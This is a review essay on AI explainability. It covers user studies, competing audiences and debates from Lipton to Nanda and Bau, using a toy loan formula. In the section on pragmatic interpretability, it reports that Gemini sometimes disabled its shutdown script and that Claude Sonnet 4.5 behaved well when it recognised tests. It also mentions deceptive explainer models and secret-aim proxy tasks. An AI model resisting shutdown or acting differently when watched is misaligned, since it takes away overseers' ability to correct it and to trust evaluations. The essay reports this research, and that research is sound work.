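Overall, participants ranked the robot that gave reasons highest. Its odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times those of the robot that announced its actions, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the robot with the numbers. The groups differed over the other two robots. The AI group's odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher were about twice the non-AI group's, and the reverse was true for the robot that announced its actions.

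The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet they ranked the robot with the numbers higher for intelligence. They took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm and thought they could use them to find faults. A few worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number. But nobody could tell from the numbers why the program rated one move above another, so the numbers were of little use for fixing faults.

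Some of the online workers were impressed for nearly the opposite reason. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the robot's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Others associated numbers with precision. They liked the plain announcements because these confirmed the robot was doing what it said.

All three robots ran on the same decision-making program, so none was more intelligent than the others. Participants had to rank them anyway, because Ehsan and colleagues did not allow ties. The AI group consistently ranked the robot that gave numbers as more intelligent than the one that gave announcements, which is still good evidence that the numbers misled them. The evidence that numbers misled the non-AI group is weaker, because it comes mostly from their written comments. Their intelligence rankings showed no clear preference for any robot, which is the correct answer.

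The study also cannot show that taking an AI course causes faith in numbers, since students who like numbers may choose such courses. It measured only impressions, in an invented emergency. The winning robot's reasons are also somewhat suspect, because a separate program generated them to sound like a person thinking aloud. They did not come from the calculation that chose the moves.

### Does AI knowledge help people read an explanation?

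*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) hypothesizes that user studies contradict one another largely because their participants know different things. Most studies recruit non-experts, and few report enough about participants' knowledge to test this. The survey recommends repeating existing studies with other groups.

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested how well 410 human-resources managers in Germany understood a dashboard on which an AI system had ranked job applicants. They grouped the managers by how highly they rated their own knowledge of AI. Each manager saw a plain version first and then a version with one of three explanations: the features that mattered, a "what if" statement of what would have changed the result, or the criteria behind the ranking. For each dashboard, the managers judged five statements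 by answering "yes", "no" or "you can't tell".

The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five, before and after the explanation appeared. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Explanation | Low AI knowledge | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| What if | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
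| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Random guessing would average about 1.7, so none of these scores is impressive. The one clear improvement is also doubtful, because that group started at 1.98, well below the other managers with high self-rated knowledge, and some of its rise may be a return to normal. No group saw the plain dashboard twice, so there is no measure of how much scores change through practice or fatigue.

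But all three explanations raised the managers' average ratings of the dashboard for qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness. When the dashboard listed the ranking criteria, managers with medium knowledge of AI rated it about half a point higher on a five-point scale but got about half a question more wrong on average. Kalff and Simbeck conclude that people need some knowledge of AI to feel the benefit of an explanation, because the rise in ratings was not significant in the low-knowledge group. But that group had only 91 people spread over three explanations, so a real benefit could easily have gone undetected.

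The fall in test scores with the ranking criteria is firmer evidence, since it was significant at every level of knowledge.

### When one audience's explanation harms another

Even a lender that knew exactly what each person needed could not always provide it without harming someone else. A refused applicant who learns the loan formula can see that cutting their debt from 30% of income to 10% would raise the score to 50 + 20 − 10 − 10 = 50, enough for approval. They could get the same score by paying the debt off or by moving it into a relative's name, which would leave the household owing as much as before.

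Explanations may harm disadvantaged applicants as well as the lender. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop where 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers considered software that screens applications to rent a flat. They had not measured the effect of its explanations, but they expected brokers and well-informed applicants to use them to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants would go on being refused.

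Explanations can also reveal trade secrets. If the lender bought its formula from another company, the lender's engineer needs to see the weights to judge whether ten points per missed payment suits a new region, but those weights are the company's product. Tomsett and colleagues suggest giving each role a different level of access, for example by showing the inner workings only to creators.

Such limits can leak. Suppose the formula is secret and the lender tells applicants only their scores. Our applicant, with an income of 40, debt of 30 and one missed payment, scored 30. Three others each differ from this applicant in one respect:

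- One has no missed payments and scores 40, so a missed payment costs 10 points.
- One has debt of 20 and scores 40, so each point of debt costs 1.
- One has an income of 60 and scores 40, so each thousand of income adds 0.5.

The starting value of 50 follows by subtraction. If the four guess that the score is a weighted sum, they can recover the whole formula by comparing letters. Recovering a large network would take far more letters, but the lender faces the same trade-off.

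Privacy creates another conflict. A loan officer may find it helpful to see the files of similar past applicants, but those applicants never agreed to this use. Tomsett and colleagues suggest withholding such examples from people in some roles. Participants in Bhatt and colleagues' workshop thought medical privacy law made explanations based on training data unlikely in healthcare.

An explanation can also suit the lender better than the person who receives it. Suresh and colleagues imagine a mortgage applicant from a redlined neighbourhood, where lenders have historically refused credit, often because of residents' race. The lender tells the applicant that earning $3,000 more would have secured the loan. This may be true and even useful, but it focuses on what the applicant could change about their own circumstances and gives them no way to tell whether the model treats their neighbourhood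 unfairly. The owners of a system ultimately decide what to disclose, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, so the applicant may never get an explanation that addresses this unfairness.

### When the interpreter is an AI system

Some researchers now design models for AI systems to read. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent repeatedly rewrite small prediction models to make them both accurate and easy for a language model to interpret. To test how easy they were to interpret, the researchers gave a language model only a printed description of a trained model and asked it questions, such as what the trained model would predict for a given input. One of the resulting designs passed 71% of the held-out tests. It predicted almost as well as the most accurate existing method they tried, which passed 17%.

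The language model, too, sometimes failed even when it had the formula. Given a weighted sum of three inputs, it answered three of four questions correctly but could not work backwards from a target output to the input that would produce it. Singh and colleagues also found that the new designs improved AI agents' data analysis by 8% to 73%, depending on the agent, as graded by another language model. No people took the tests, so the scores don't show whether a person would find these models easier to read.

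Other AI agents interpret neural networks on behalf of people. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built one that runs experiments on a network's components and describes what each does (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026). Its descriptions came fairly close to those of human experts on six published tasks. But the language model behind it appeared to have memorised at least one published answer, and could guess others from superficial clues. The experts' answers were not fully reliable either. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but in a check of 150 texts, it attended most strongly to that word or fragment only 42% of the time. Barez and colleagues add that some current tools for looking inside networks give such agents no clear advantage.

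Suppose an agent of this kind correctly tells the lender's engineer that a new model penalises missed payments more heavily in one region. The engineer has learned a fact, but whether they understand the model better depends on what they can do with that fact, such as predicting the score of an applicant the agent never mentioned. Zhu and colleagues argue more generally that an AI system's explanation does not by itself produce understanding in a person. Whether the person grasps the explanation is a separate question from whether evidence supports it.

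Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, come closest to answering the second question. They showed 128 people charts that explained a model's behaviour, with and without a commentary by a language model. With the commentary, people's ratings of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of five, and their trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People with the least experience of such charts gained most. But Truss and colleagues did not test people's actual understanding, and among the managers Kalff and Simbeck studied, ratings rose while test scores fell. Some commentaries also included promotional statements about the method, such as that similar charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. These could increase trust without improving understanding.

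Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want the language model to act more like a teacher, working out what a person already knows and helping them understand it better over a conversation. They accept that this suits high-stakes safety work less well, because the model might be deceptive. With the loan formula, an engineer could catch a false explanation by changing one missed payment to none and seeing whether the score rises by ten. With a large network, the engineer can check some of the model's explanations this way but has to take most of them on trust.

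## What is the understanding for?

How well someone needs to understand a model depends on what they plan to do with that understanding. An engineer, for example, may accept an explanation on trust if little depends on it.

### Gaps in the specification

Doshi-Velez and Kim attribute the need for explanations to incompleteness, meaning gaps in what people have specified, rather than to uncertainty. The lender could face either problem with the loan formula.

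Suppose 8 of the last 100 borrowers who scored between 50 and 59 failed to repay. The standard statistical range for the true default rate is then about 3% to 13%. With 10,000 such loans and the same share of defaults, the range would be 7.5% to 8.5%. The lender knows how large this uncertainty is and can reduce it by collecting more records.

Suppose some applicants missed a payment because they were in hospital, and the lender has never decided whether such payments should count against them. More repayment records won't settle this, because it depends on what the lender wants. The formula subtracts ten points whatever the reason. If an explanation lists "missed payment: −10", a loan officer who knows about the hospital stay can notice the problem. Doshi-Velez and Kim see the job of an explanation as letting people see the effects of a gap in the specification, even though it doesn't fill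 the gap.

They describe five scenarios in which such gaps arise:

- **Scientific understanding.** A researcher wants knowledge, but nobody can completely state what knowledge is. The best the researcher can do is ask for explanations and try to turn them into knowledge.
- **Safety.** Engineers can't list every situation in which a semi-autonomous car might fail, so they can't test them all.
- **Ethics.** A lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to write into a program.
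- **Mismatched objectives.** Developers may design a clinical system to control cholesterol and forget to consider whether patients will stick to the treatment.
- **Trade-offs.** A developer may have exact measures of privacy and accuracy without knowing how much of one it costs to get more of the other.

Trade-offs fit the thesis least well. The developer could measure accuracy at several levels of privacy and plot the results. Someone would still have to choose a point on the curve, even with an explanation of the model.

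Doshi-Velez and Kim include mail-sorting machines and aircraft collision avoidance systems among their examples of systems that need no explanation. An error in collision avoidance could kill hundreds of people, so the exemption must rest on how thoroughly engineers have studied and validated these systems. High stakes alone therefore don't create a need for explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim also base their proposals for testing explanations, and for grouping tasks that call for similar ones, on this account of why people need explanations.

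### When one aim gets in the way of another

Lipton had made a similar point a year earlier. The usual measures of a model compare its outputs with the right answers, so someone who also asks for an interpretation probably wants something those measures leave out. An employer, for example, wants hiring decisions to be ethical and legal as well as productive, but ethics and legality are hard to express as a number to maximise. Lipton groups the reasons people want interpretations under five headings.

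| Motive | What someone hopes for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Confidence in handing decisions to the model | A model that errs only where people also err |
| Causality | Ideas about causes that scientists can test | A link between smoking and lung cancer |
| Transferability | Assurance that the model will work in new conditions | The pneumonia model, once a hospital uses it to decide who needs urgent care |
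| Informativeness | Help with the person's own decision | A suggested diagnosis with similar past cases |
| Fairness | Assurance that decisions meet ethical standards | Predictions of reoffending that courts use |

Trust is the hardest of these to define. If it only means confidence that a model is accurate, a good test result provides it and interpretability adds nothing. It may instead mean feeling at ease with the model, or knowing which cases it gets wrong. Suppose two loan models are each right 90% of the time, but one makes mistakes that a loan officer would also have made. A lender could more safely hand decisions to that model, while the other would need human supervision.

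An explanation can serve one of these motives and fail another. Lipton mentions models that forecast crime to help police decide where to send officers. Imagine two districts that each have 100 burglaries a year. The police patrol the first more heavily, so they record 60 burglaries there and 30 in the second. A model trained on these records predicts 60 and 30, and if the patrols stay the same, next year's records will match.

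If a police chief asks why the forecast for the first district is higher, a true answer is that the district had more recorded burglaries last year. That gives the chief a reason to trust the forecast as a prediction of the records, but it doesn't reveal that the two districts have equal amounts of crime. If the chief responds by moving more officers to the first district, they will record an even larger share of its burglaries, and the next forecast will be more lopsided. To judge whether the forecast is fair, the chief would need to know how the police collect their records, which is information the model doesn't contain.

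### Asking people what they want

Researchers often justify interpretability work by saying that doctors won't accept a neural network's diagnosis without reasons. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) complains that few of these researchers have asked doctors what they would accept. He wants researchers to find out what the people involved want, and then ask whether it is reasonable and feasible.

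Interpretation can't satisfy every request for an explanation. A refused applicant might object that a program shouldn't decide who gets a loan if it doesn't know what a loan is. Lipton argues that no method of interpretation can show that a model understands loans if it has only learned to match inputs to known answers. A present-day language model could discuss what a loan is, but adding one to the loan formula wouldn't change how the formula scores anyone. The applicant's request may be reasonable, but the lender could meet it only by changing who or what makes the decision.

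Lipton also thinks people blame neural networks for problems that simpler models share. A weighted sum doesn't separate causes from coincidences either, so switching to one doesn't help a doctor who wants to know what causes a disease.

In *What is Interpretable?* (2018), doctors rated how useful they found several kinds of evidence about a neural network. They gave the lowest ratings to linear approximations, which are weighted sums that imitate the network. Computer scientists had expected these to raise doctors' confidence about as much as decision trees would. Doctors also rated information about how the model was built and trained nearly as highly as details of the data, though the computer scientists had expected little from it. The study found no significant differences between the two groups' results, so this is at most a hint that developers misjudge doctors. It also doesn't show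 which evidence would help a doctor make a better decision.

The complaint about doctors has some truth, though. *What Clinicians Want* (2019), a pilot study with ten clinical stakeholders, notes that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that hospital staff will use a system. In pilots of models for cardiac arrest and sepsis, getting staff to adopt the models and keep using them had been harder than expected. Explanations might not have solved the problem, since staff can neglect a system for many other reasons.

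### Reaching the aim by other means

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that an explanation is often not the best way for people to get what they want. Krishnan first objects that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a given technical feature makes an algorithm interpretable. Krishnan then observes that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If they can achieve these ends without interpreting the model, treating interpretability as the goal "artificially constrains the solution space".

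Justification is the clearest case. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, relays Krishnan's comparison to a person who is asked to justify an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. The description could be true without giving any reason to accept the answer. Similarly, the sum behind the applicant's score doesn't justify the ten-point penalty for a missed payment. Repayment records might justify it, and the lender can collect them without looking inside the model.

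The same goes for some kinds of discrimination. The lender needs only the model's decisions and the repayment records to find out whether the model approves men more often than equally reliable women.

Doshi-Velez and Kim would agree with much of this. They point out that research on fairness and privacy flourished without interpretability once researchers had defined those aims formally. Their thesis concerns aims that nobody has yet defined, where Krishnan's alternatives are weaker. The pneumonia model, for example, predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Hospital staff could find this by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the results, but they would first have to suspect a problem with how the model treats asthma. A doctor reading through the model's weights might notice the odd weight for asthma without looking for it.

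Krishnan could reply that a computer can try every condition. With 50 conditions, this takes only 50 comparisons, plus 1,225 more to check every pair. But a printed list of the results would show the doctor how the model responds to each condition, and many researchers would call that an explanation. Whether Krishnan's alternative avoids interpretability therefore depends on how broadly one uses the word, which somewhat supports the opening complaint about its meaning.

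The argument is weakest when understanding is itself the goal. If a scientist wants to know how a network recognises tumours, nothing else can substitute for that understanding. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

### When proven results are enough

The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in 2019. As Grote (2023) explains in *The Allure of Simplicity*, London starts from the fact that doctors can often treat people before they understand the causes involved. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Trusting a plausible explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

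London therefore wants hospitals to judge AI models as they judge other treatments, preferably by randomised trials that compare the outcomes of patients cared for with and without the model. If patients do better with it, the hospital can use it even though nobody knows how it works.

This conflicts with Doshi-Velez and Kim's thesis less than it seems to, because they exempt systems that are well studied and validated in real use. A trial could also expose some gaps in a specification. For example, researchers who measured heart attacks as well as cholesterol could discover that patients were abandoning the treatment the system recommended.

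But a trial measures only what its designers choose to measure. The invented results below are for a model that decides which pneumonia patients get urgent care. Each half of the trial has 10,000 patients.

| Patients | Deaths without the model | Deaths with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with asthma | 25 | 50 |
| 9,500 others | 950 | 760 |
| All 10,000 | 975 | 810 |

Overall, the model prevents 165 deaths, so it looks like a success by London's standard. However, twice as many patients with asthma die. Researchers would see this if they reported asthma separately, but they would need a reason to. Someone who inspected the model beforehand might have found the problem before any patients died because of it. But if a hospital rejected the model because nobody could inspect it, 165 more patients would die, so the example supports inspecting models more than it supports banning opaque ones.

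Grote identifies two purposes in medicine that a model's opacity hinders. One is making sure that the model works outside its training conditions, and the other is helping clinicians make good decisions with it.

He doubts that trials can secure the first. A drug that works in a trial often works in ordinary hospitals, but a model can fail at another hospital in the same city because staff there label data differently or use different cameras. One model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, outperformed specialists during training. When a hospital in Thailand used it, the model couldn't grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

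This is a good reason to test a model wherever a hospital plans to use it, but a weaker reason to make it interpretable, because nobody needed to understand the network to discover that the room was too dark. Grote's other example makes a better case for interpretability. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays and found that many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. The models were accurate on familiar data, so measuring their accuracy there did not reveal the problem. Even so, Grote says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. Developers might get the same result by using larger and more varied data, though medical data are scarce and privacy rules make them hard to share.

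The second purpose is to help a doctor who disagrees with the model decide whether to overrule it. If the doctor can't tell whether its prediction rests on sound medical evidence, they have little basis for overruling it. The problem is greater when the model is usually much better than the doctor, as some models are at predicting kidney failure. Grote adds that junior clinicians tend to defer to a model, which could stop them from becoming experts. He objects that London's approach leaves doctors with little to do except defer.

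Because doctors decide whether to follow a model's advice, a less accurate model might sometimes lead to better care. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. If an opaque model is right 90% of the time but they follow it in only half their cases, they will be right 85% of the time overall. If a readable model is right 88% of the time and they follow it in 90% of their cases, they will be right about 87% of the time. This assumes that they are no more likely to follow good advice than bad. If the readable model made them more willing to accept its errors, the advantage could disappear.

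London has a good reply here. A trial of doctors using each model would show which one led to better care, taking into account the advice they ignored and the errors they accepted. Grote himself praises London for insisting on patient outcomes, since a more accurate diagnosis doesn't always improve a patient's health.

Grote prefers models designed to be interpretable from the start, especially ones that combine deep learning with parts a clinician can follow. He admits that, as far as he knew in 2023, nobody had tested in realistic clinical settings whether post-hoc explanations benefit medical professionals. He shows well where opacity could do harm, but he is less persuasive on whether explanations would prevent it.

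### Judging research by the decisions it enables

The same argument about aims now appears in research on the insides of neural networks. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Hadas Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by what it enables people to do. They call research actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability research, and they define an action as a decision that someone would not have made without the insight.

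They rate work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, which is how much evidence shows that the action helps. Suppose the lender's engineer discovers that missed payments predict default less well in one region. A note that this "could inform future lending policy" would rate low on both. A proposal to cut the penalty there from ten points to six would be concrete but untested. If a trial then showed that the change let the lender approve more good borrowers without more defaults, the work would rate high on both.

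Orgad and colleagues also list who might act on an interpretation:

| Audience | What they might do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data, or remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points, and methods for changing behaviour |
| Engineers who deploy AI | Fix failures in a particular application | Explanations of the model's errors |
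| Experts in the subject, such as doctors | Check the reasoning and improve how they work | Explanations in terms of their subject |
| End users | Trust or override an output | A broad rationale in ordinary language, or controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules | Summaries of the whole system |

The refused loan applicant doesn't fit easily into any row, because they don't use the model and can't override its output. Orgad and colleagues discuss such people separately, under "actionable explainability", which covers advice such as raising one's income to get a loan.

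Their definition of an action may also exclude some examinations that are worth doing. A regulator might examine the loan formula, find nothing wrong and let the lender carry on as before. If the regulator would have done so without the examination, no decision changed. Under the definition, the examination would then count only if it led to something else, such as the regulator deciding to inspect the lender less often.

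Orgad and colleagues want interpretability researchers to test their methods against ordinary ones, such as rewording the instructions to a model or training it further. Researchers often omit this comparison, which is the most useful part of the proposal. In the AxBench benchmark, these two ordinary methods often beat interpretability methods at steering a language model's behaviour. Such comparisons test Krishnan's claim directly, because they show when people can achieve an aim just as well without interpreting anything.

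Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. Since the workshop was about actionability, the share might be higher in the field as a whole, though the workshop's reviewers may also have applied a stricter standard.

### Useful problems or open curiosity

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind work on mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network through its internal parts and what they compute. Their team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but in December 2025 they announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now picks problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and tries the simplest methods on them first.

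Each project has a distant goal, which the team calls a North Star, and a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models to measure progress. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI systems, the proxy task might be to train a model to have a secret aim and see whether other researchers can uncover it.

The change came partly from disappointment with sparse autoencoders, tools that try to separate a network's tangled activity into cleaner concepts. The team spent much of 2024 on them and made them better at reconstructing the original activity, without learning what the improvement was good for. It learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that detectors built on these cleaner concepts would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. The tools were still good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for.

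Another case shows that a problem may need little interpretation. Google's Gemini model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The researchers read the reasoning the model had written out instead of examining the network. The model appeared confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. When the researchers made clear in the instructions that shutdown came first, it always complied.

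*A Pragmatic Vision* allows limited curiosity-driven research. It recommends starting in a promising area, exploring for a fixed period and then looking for a task that shows the findings matter. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. Orgad and colleagues also emphasize results, but they count improvements in performance as well as safety.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, answered Nanda that month in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) with a story about Venetian glass. He recalls that by 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles, a very useful trade. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to improve the telescope, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the telescope could show ships long before they were visible to the eye. He then turned it from ships to the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter.

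Bau divides his laboratory's research by purpose. Some is adversarial, meant to detect when a model's output differs from its internal representations. Some is meant to help people understand more of the world, and Bau considers this the most important kind. The rest is scientific and concerns what thinking, belief and meaning are, now that researchers have a second example of intelligence they can take apart. Bau thinks these questions are worth pursuing even if the answers have no practical use.

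A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed, revised the passage and said he hadn't meant to recommend "idle random musings". This brings him closer to Nanda, since both now want curiosity to have some direction. They still disagree about who should set that direction and how soon the work should produce useful results. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* took Bau's side, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their discoveries would change the world.

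Famous successes are weak evidence for this, because people remember Galileo and forget the curious researchers who found nothing. A better test would be to take a complete set of curiosity-driven projects from, say, five years ago and count how many led to something useful that a project with a set task would probably have missed. One promising case, cited by Orgad and colleagues, is a 2021 study in which Geva and colleagues described part of a language model as a kind of memory. They recommended no specific action, but others later built on their work to edit facts stored in models.

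The best evidence for the pragmatic approach would be that methods chosen through proxy tasks keep working on later, more capable models, and do so more often than methods chosen in other ways. Orgad and colleagues' proposal would gain support if papers that named an audience and an action changed more decisions than similar papers that didn't.

The leading example in *A Pragmatic Vision* supports both sides. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers suppressed this recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. The method was simple and the result useful, as Nanda's team would want, but the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. According to Google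 DeepMind, Jack Lindsey, who leads the team that did the work, finds objective tasks useful for checking final results but not much help along the way. Nanda's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so others may not be able to copy its approach.

Proxy tasks also bring back the problem Doshi-Velez and Kim began with, because a proxy task is itself a specification and can leave out something that matters. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes that it should lie. The detector could score perfectly on the task and still miss every lie the model planned more carefully.

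## What kind of reasoning should an explanation support?

Someone who wants a different decision has to reason differently from someone who wants to change the program that made it. Zhou and Danks base their account of intelligibility on this difference, using "intelligibility" as an umbrella term for interpretability, explainability and similar properties.

Zhou and Danks start with an argument for not bothering with intelligibility. People can understand only some of the available models, so the most accurate of those can at most equal the most accurate model overall. Developers under constant pressure to improve accuracy will therefore treat intelligibility as a luxury. Zhou and Danks reply, much as Lipton did, that people usually want more from a model than accuracy.

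### Affectees, Users and Engineers

Zhou and Danks sort people by their goals instead of their jobs. For example, anyone who wants to understand a system's inner workings counts as an Engineer.

*Affectees* are people like the refused applicant, whose goals the system affects although they neither use nor build it. At most, they control some of the inputs. They need difference-making intelligibility, which means knowing which inputs, if different, would have changed the output. In Zhou and Danks's example, someone identified by a face recognition system needs to know which aspects of their appearance, the surroundings or the camera made the difference. Developers can provide this fairly easily, even for a deep network, because they can find the difference-makers by feeding the system test inputs.

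*Users*, such as the loan officer, work with the system to achieve something. They need function-based intelligibility, which means knowing what the system is for and where it works. The officer should know that the lender designed the score to predict repayment, and that nobody has tried the formula on incomes above 70. Zhou and Danks argue that trust based only on a good track record is fragile, because a User can't tell whether a new case resembles the old ones. The design documents should contain much of the missing information, if the developers recorded their reasoning and tested the system properly.

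*Engineers* want to change the system, so they need causal-process intelligibility. This covers the architecture, the parameters, the training, and the internal states and how they affect one another. Zhou and Danks thought in 2020 that deep networks almost never offered this. Even a system made of understandable parts can lack it if the parts interact in complicated ways. Companies may want to keep these details secret, and on this account they can do so without depriving Affectees or Users of anything they need.

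*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) argues that a model's inner workings can be relevant to the people it affects, contrary to a common view. These people may want an explanation of only one output, but the best explanation of that output may draw on the model and its training. Suppose the lender trained its formula on records from another region. The applicant could use this fact to dispute the refusal, but could not discover it by testing the formula, however many inputs they tried.

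This applicant wants to argue against the formula, and contesting a decision seems to be a goal that Zhou and Danks's three groups don't cover well. Zhou and Danks accept that the groups may not cover every goal. Because they allow people to move between groups, they could answer that the applicant has acquired an Engineer's goals, but the applicant isn't trying to improve the formula.

### Knowing what a program computes but not how

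Zhou and Danks illustrate difference-making intelligibility with the function f(x, y) = x² − y². Someone who knows that a program computes this function can predict its output for any two numbers and how changing either number would affect it. They still don't know how the program arrives at the output, because infinitely many algorithms compute the same function. One program might square both numbers and subtract, while another multiplies their sum by their difference. Given 7 and 3, the first computes 49 − 9 and the second computes 10 × 4, which both equal 40.

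An Affectee doesn't need to know which program is running, but an Engineer might. If the machine rounds every step to four significant digits and the inputs are 1,001 and 1,000, the squaring program gets 1,002,000 − 1,000,000 = 2,000. The multiplying program gets 2,001 × 1 = 2,001, which is correct. To fix the error, an Engineer has to know how the program works.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes a similar distinction for neural networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's. On ordinary numbers, the squaring recipe would be a behaviourally faithful explanation of the multiplying program, but it would describe the wrong steps.

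Difference-makers, like the weights in Lipton's flu model, describe the system and need not be causes in the world. In Zhou and Danks's example, a symptom changes a program's diagnosis, but suppressing the symptom won't cure the disease.

### Dividing up the score

The applicant can reason about difference-makers in several ways, even with a formula as short as the lender's. One is attribution, which gives each input a share of the output and needs a starting point. Say the lender's average applicant has an income of 50, debt of 20 and no missed payments, and so scores 50 + 25 − 20 = 55. The refused applicant scored 30, which is 25 points lower. The shares are:

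- **Income:** 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5
- **Debt:** −(30 − 20) = −10
- **Missed payments:** −10 × (1 − 0) = −10

A different starting point gives different shares. If the starting point is a borrower with an income of 40, debt of 10 and no missed payments, who scores 60, the applicant's shares are 0, −20 and −10. Both sets are correct, so an attribution isn't much use to someone who doesn't know the starting point.

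The calculation is easy because the loan formula only adds and subtracts. In many models the inputs interact, so the effect of one depends on the values of the others. A popular method, Shapley values, handles this by switching the inputs from their starting values to their real ones, one at a time, in every possible order. Each input's share is its average effect across those orders. For the loan formula, every order gives the same shares.

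### What would have changed the decision

The applicant needed 20 more points. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have supplied them.

| Input | Share, compared with the average applicant | Most that changing it alone could add |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −5 | 15, by rising to 70 |
| Debt | −10 | 30, by falling to 0 |
| Missed payments | −10 | 10, by falling to 0 |

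Debt is the only input that can add 20 points on its own, by falling from 30 to 10. The attribution gives debt and missed payments equal shares because each puts this applicant ten points below the average applicant. But there is only one missed payment to remove, while debt can fall much further. An applicant who saw only the attribution might spend weeks getting a bank to correct the missed payment, then score 40 and be refused again.

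Two smaller changes can also work together. With no missed payments and an income of 60, the applicant would score 50 + 30 − 30 = 50.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs where changing all of them changes the decision but changing only some of them doesn't. If the applicant's figures can take any value the formula accepts, debt alone is such a set, and so are income and missed payments together.

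The answer changes if the inputs can take only certain values. In their comparisons, Fernández-Loría and colleagues mostly replace an input with its average. An average debt of 20 would give the applicant a score of 40, and so would having no missed payments. An average income would give 35. Short of changing every input, the only way to reach 50 is to combine average debt with no missed payments, so the explanation is now debt and missed payments. Fernández-Loría and colleagues leave the choice of replacement values to people who know the field. They think averages could satisfy a manager who asks why the lender rejected an application, but perhaps not an applicant who wants to know how to get one approved.

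They also object to using attributions to explain decisions. In one of their examples, a system has three yes-or-no inputs and acts on any score of 1 or more. When all three are "yes", the score is 22, and the Shapley shares are 6, 6 and 10. But the input with the largest share never affects the decision. It adds to the score only when at least one of the others is "yes", and either of those is enough on its own to reach 1.

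Dividing up the decision instead of the score removes this problem but leaves another. Suppose two banks check card payments. The first flags a payment if it comes from abroad or from a casino, and the second only if it comes from a casino abroad. Both flag a payment from a foreign casino, and each fact gets half the responsibility at both banks. These equal shares don't show which rule a bank uses, so a customer can't learn from them whether avoiding the flag would have required changing both facts, as at the first bank, or just either one, as at the second.

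This is a good argument against treating attributions as advice, but a weaker one against using them to study the score itself. Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they criticise were not made to explain decisions. The lender's engineer may care about a ten-point effect even when it changes nobody's result.

### Facts that guarantee a refusal

The applicant could also ask which facts were enough to rule out approval, whatever else was in the file. A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the decision and contains no unnecessary facts. One can find these sets by keeping some of the applicant's facts as they are and giving the other inputs their most favourable values.

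| Facts that stay the same | Most favourable values for the rest | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40 | No debt, no missed payments | 70 | Approval |
| Debt 30 | Income 70, no missed payments | 55 | Approval |
| One missed payment | Income 70, no debt | 75 | Approval |
| Income 40, one missed payment | No debt | 60 | Approval |
| Debt 30, one missed payment | Income 70 | 45 | Refusal |
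| Income 40, debt 30 | No missed payments | 40 | Refusal |

Debt combined with either the missed payment or income guarantees refusal, but no single fact does. Changing the debt alone can therefore reverse the decision. If only the missed payment is removed, income and debt still guarantee refusal.

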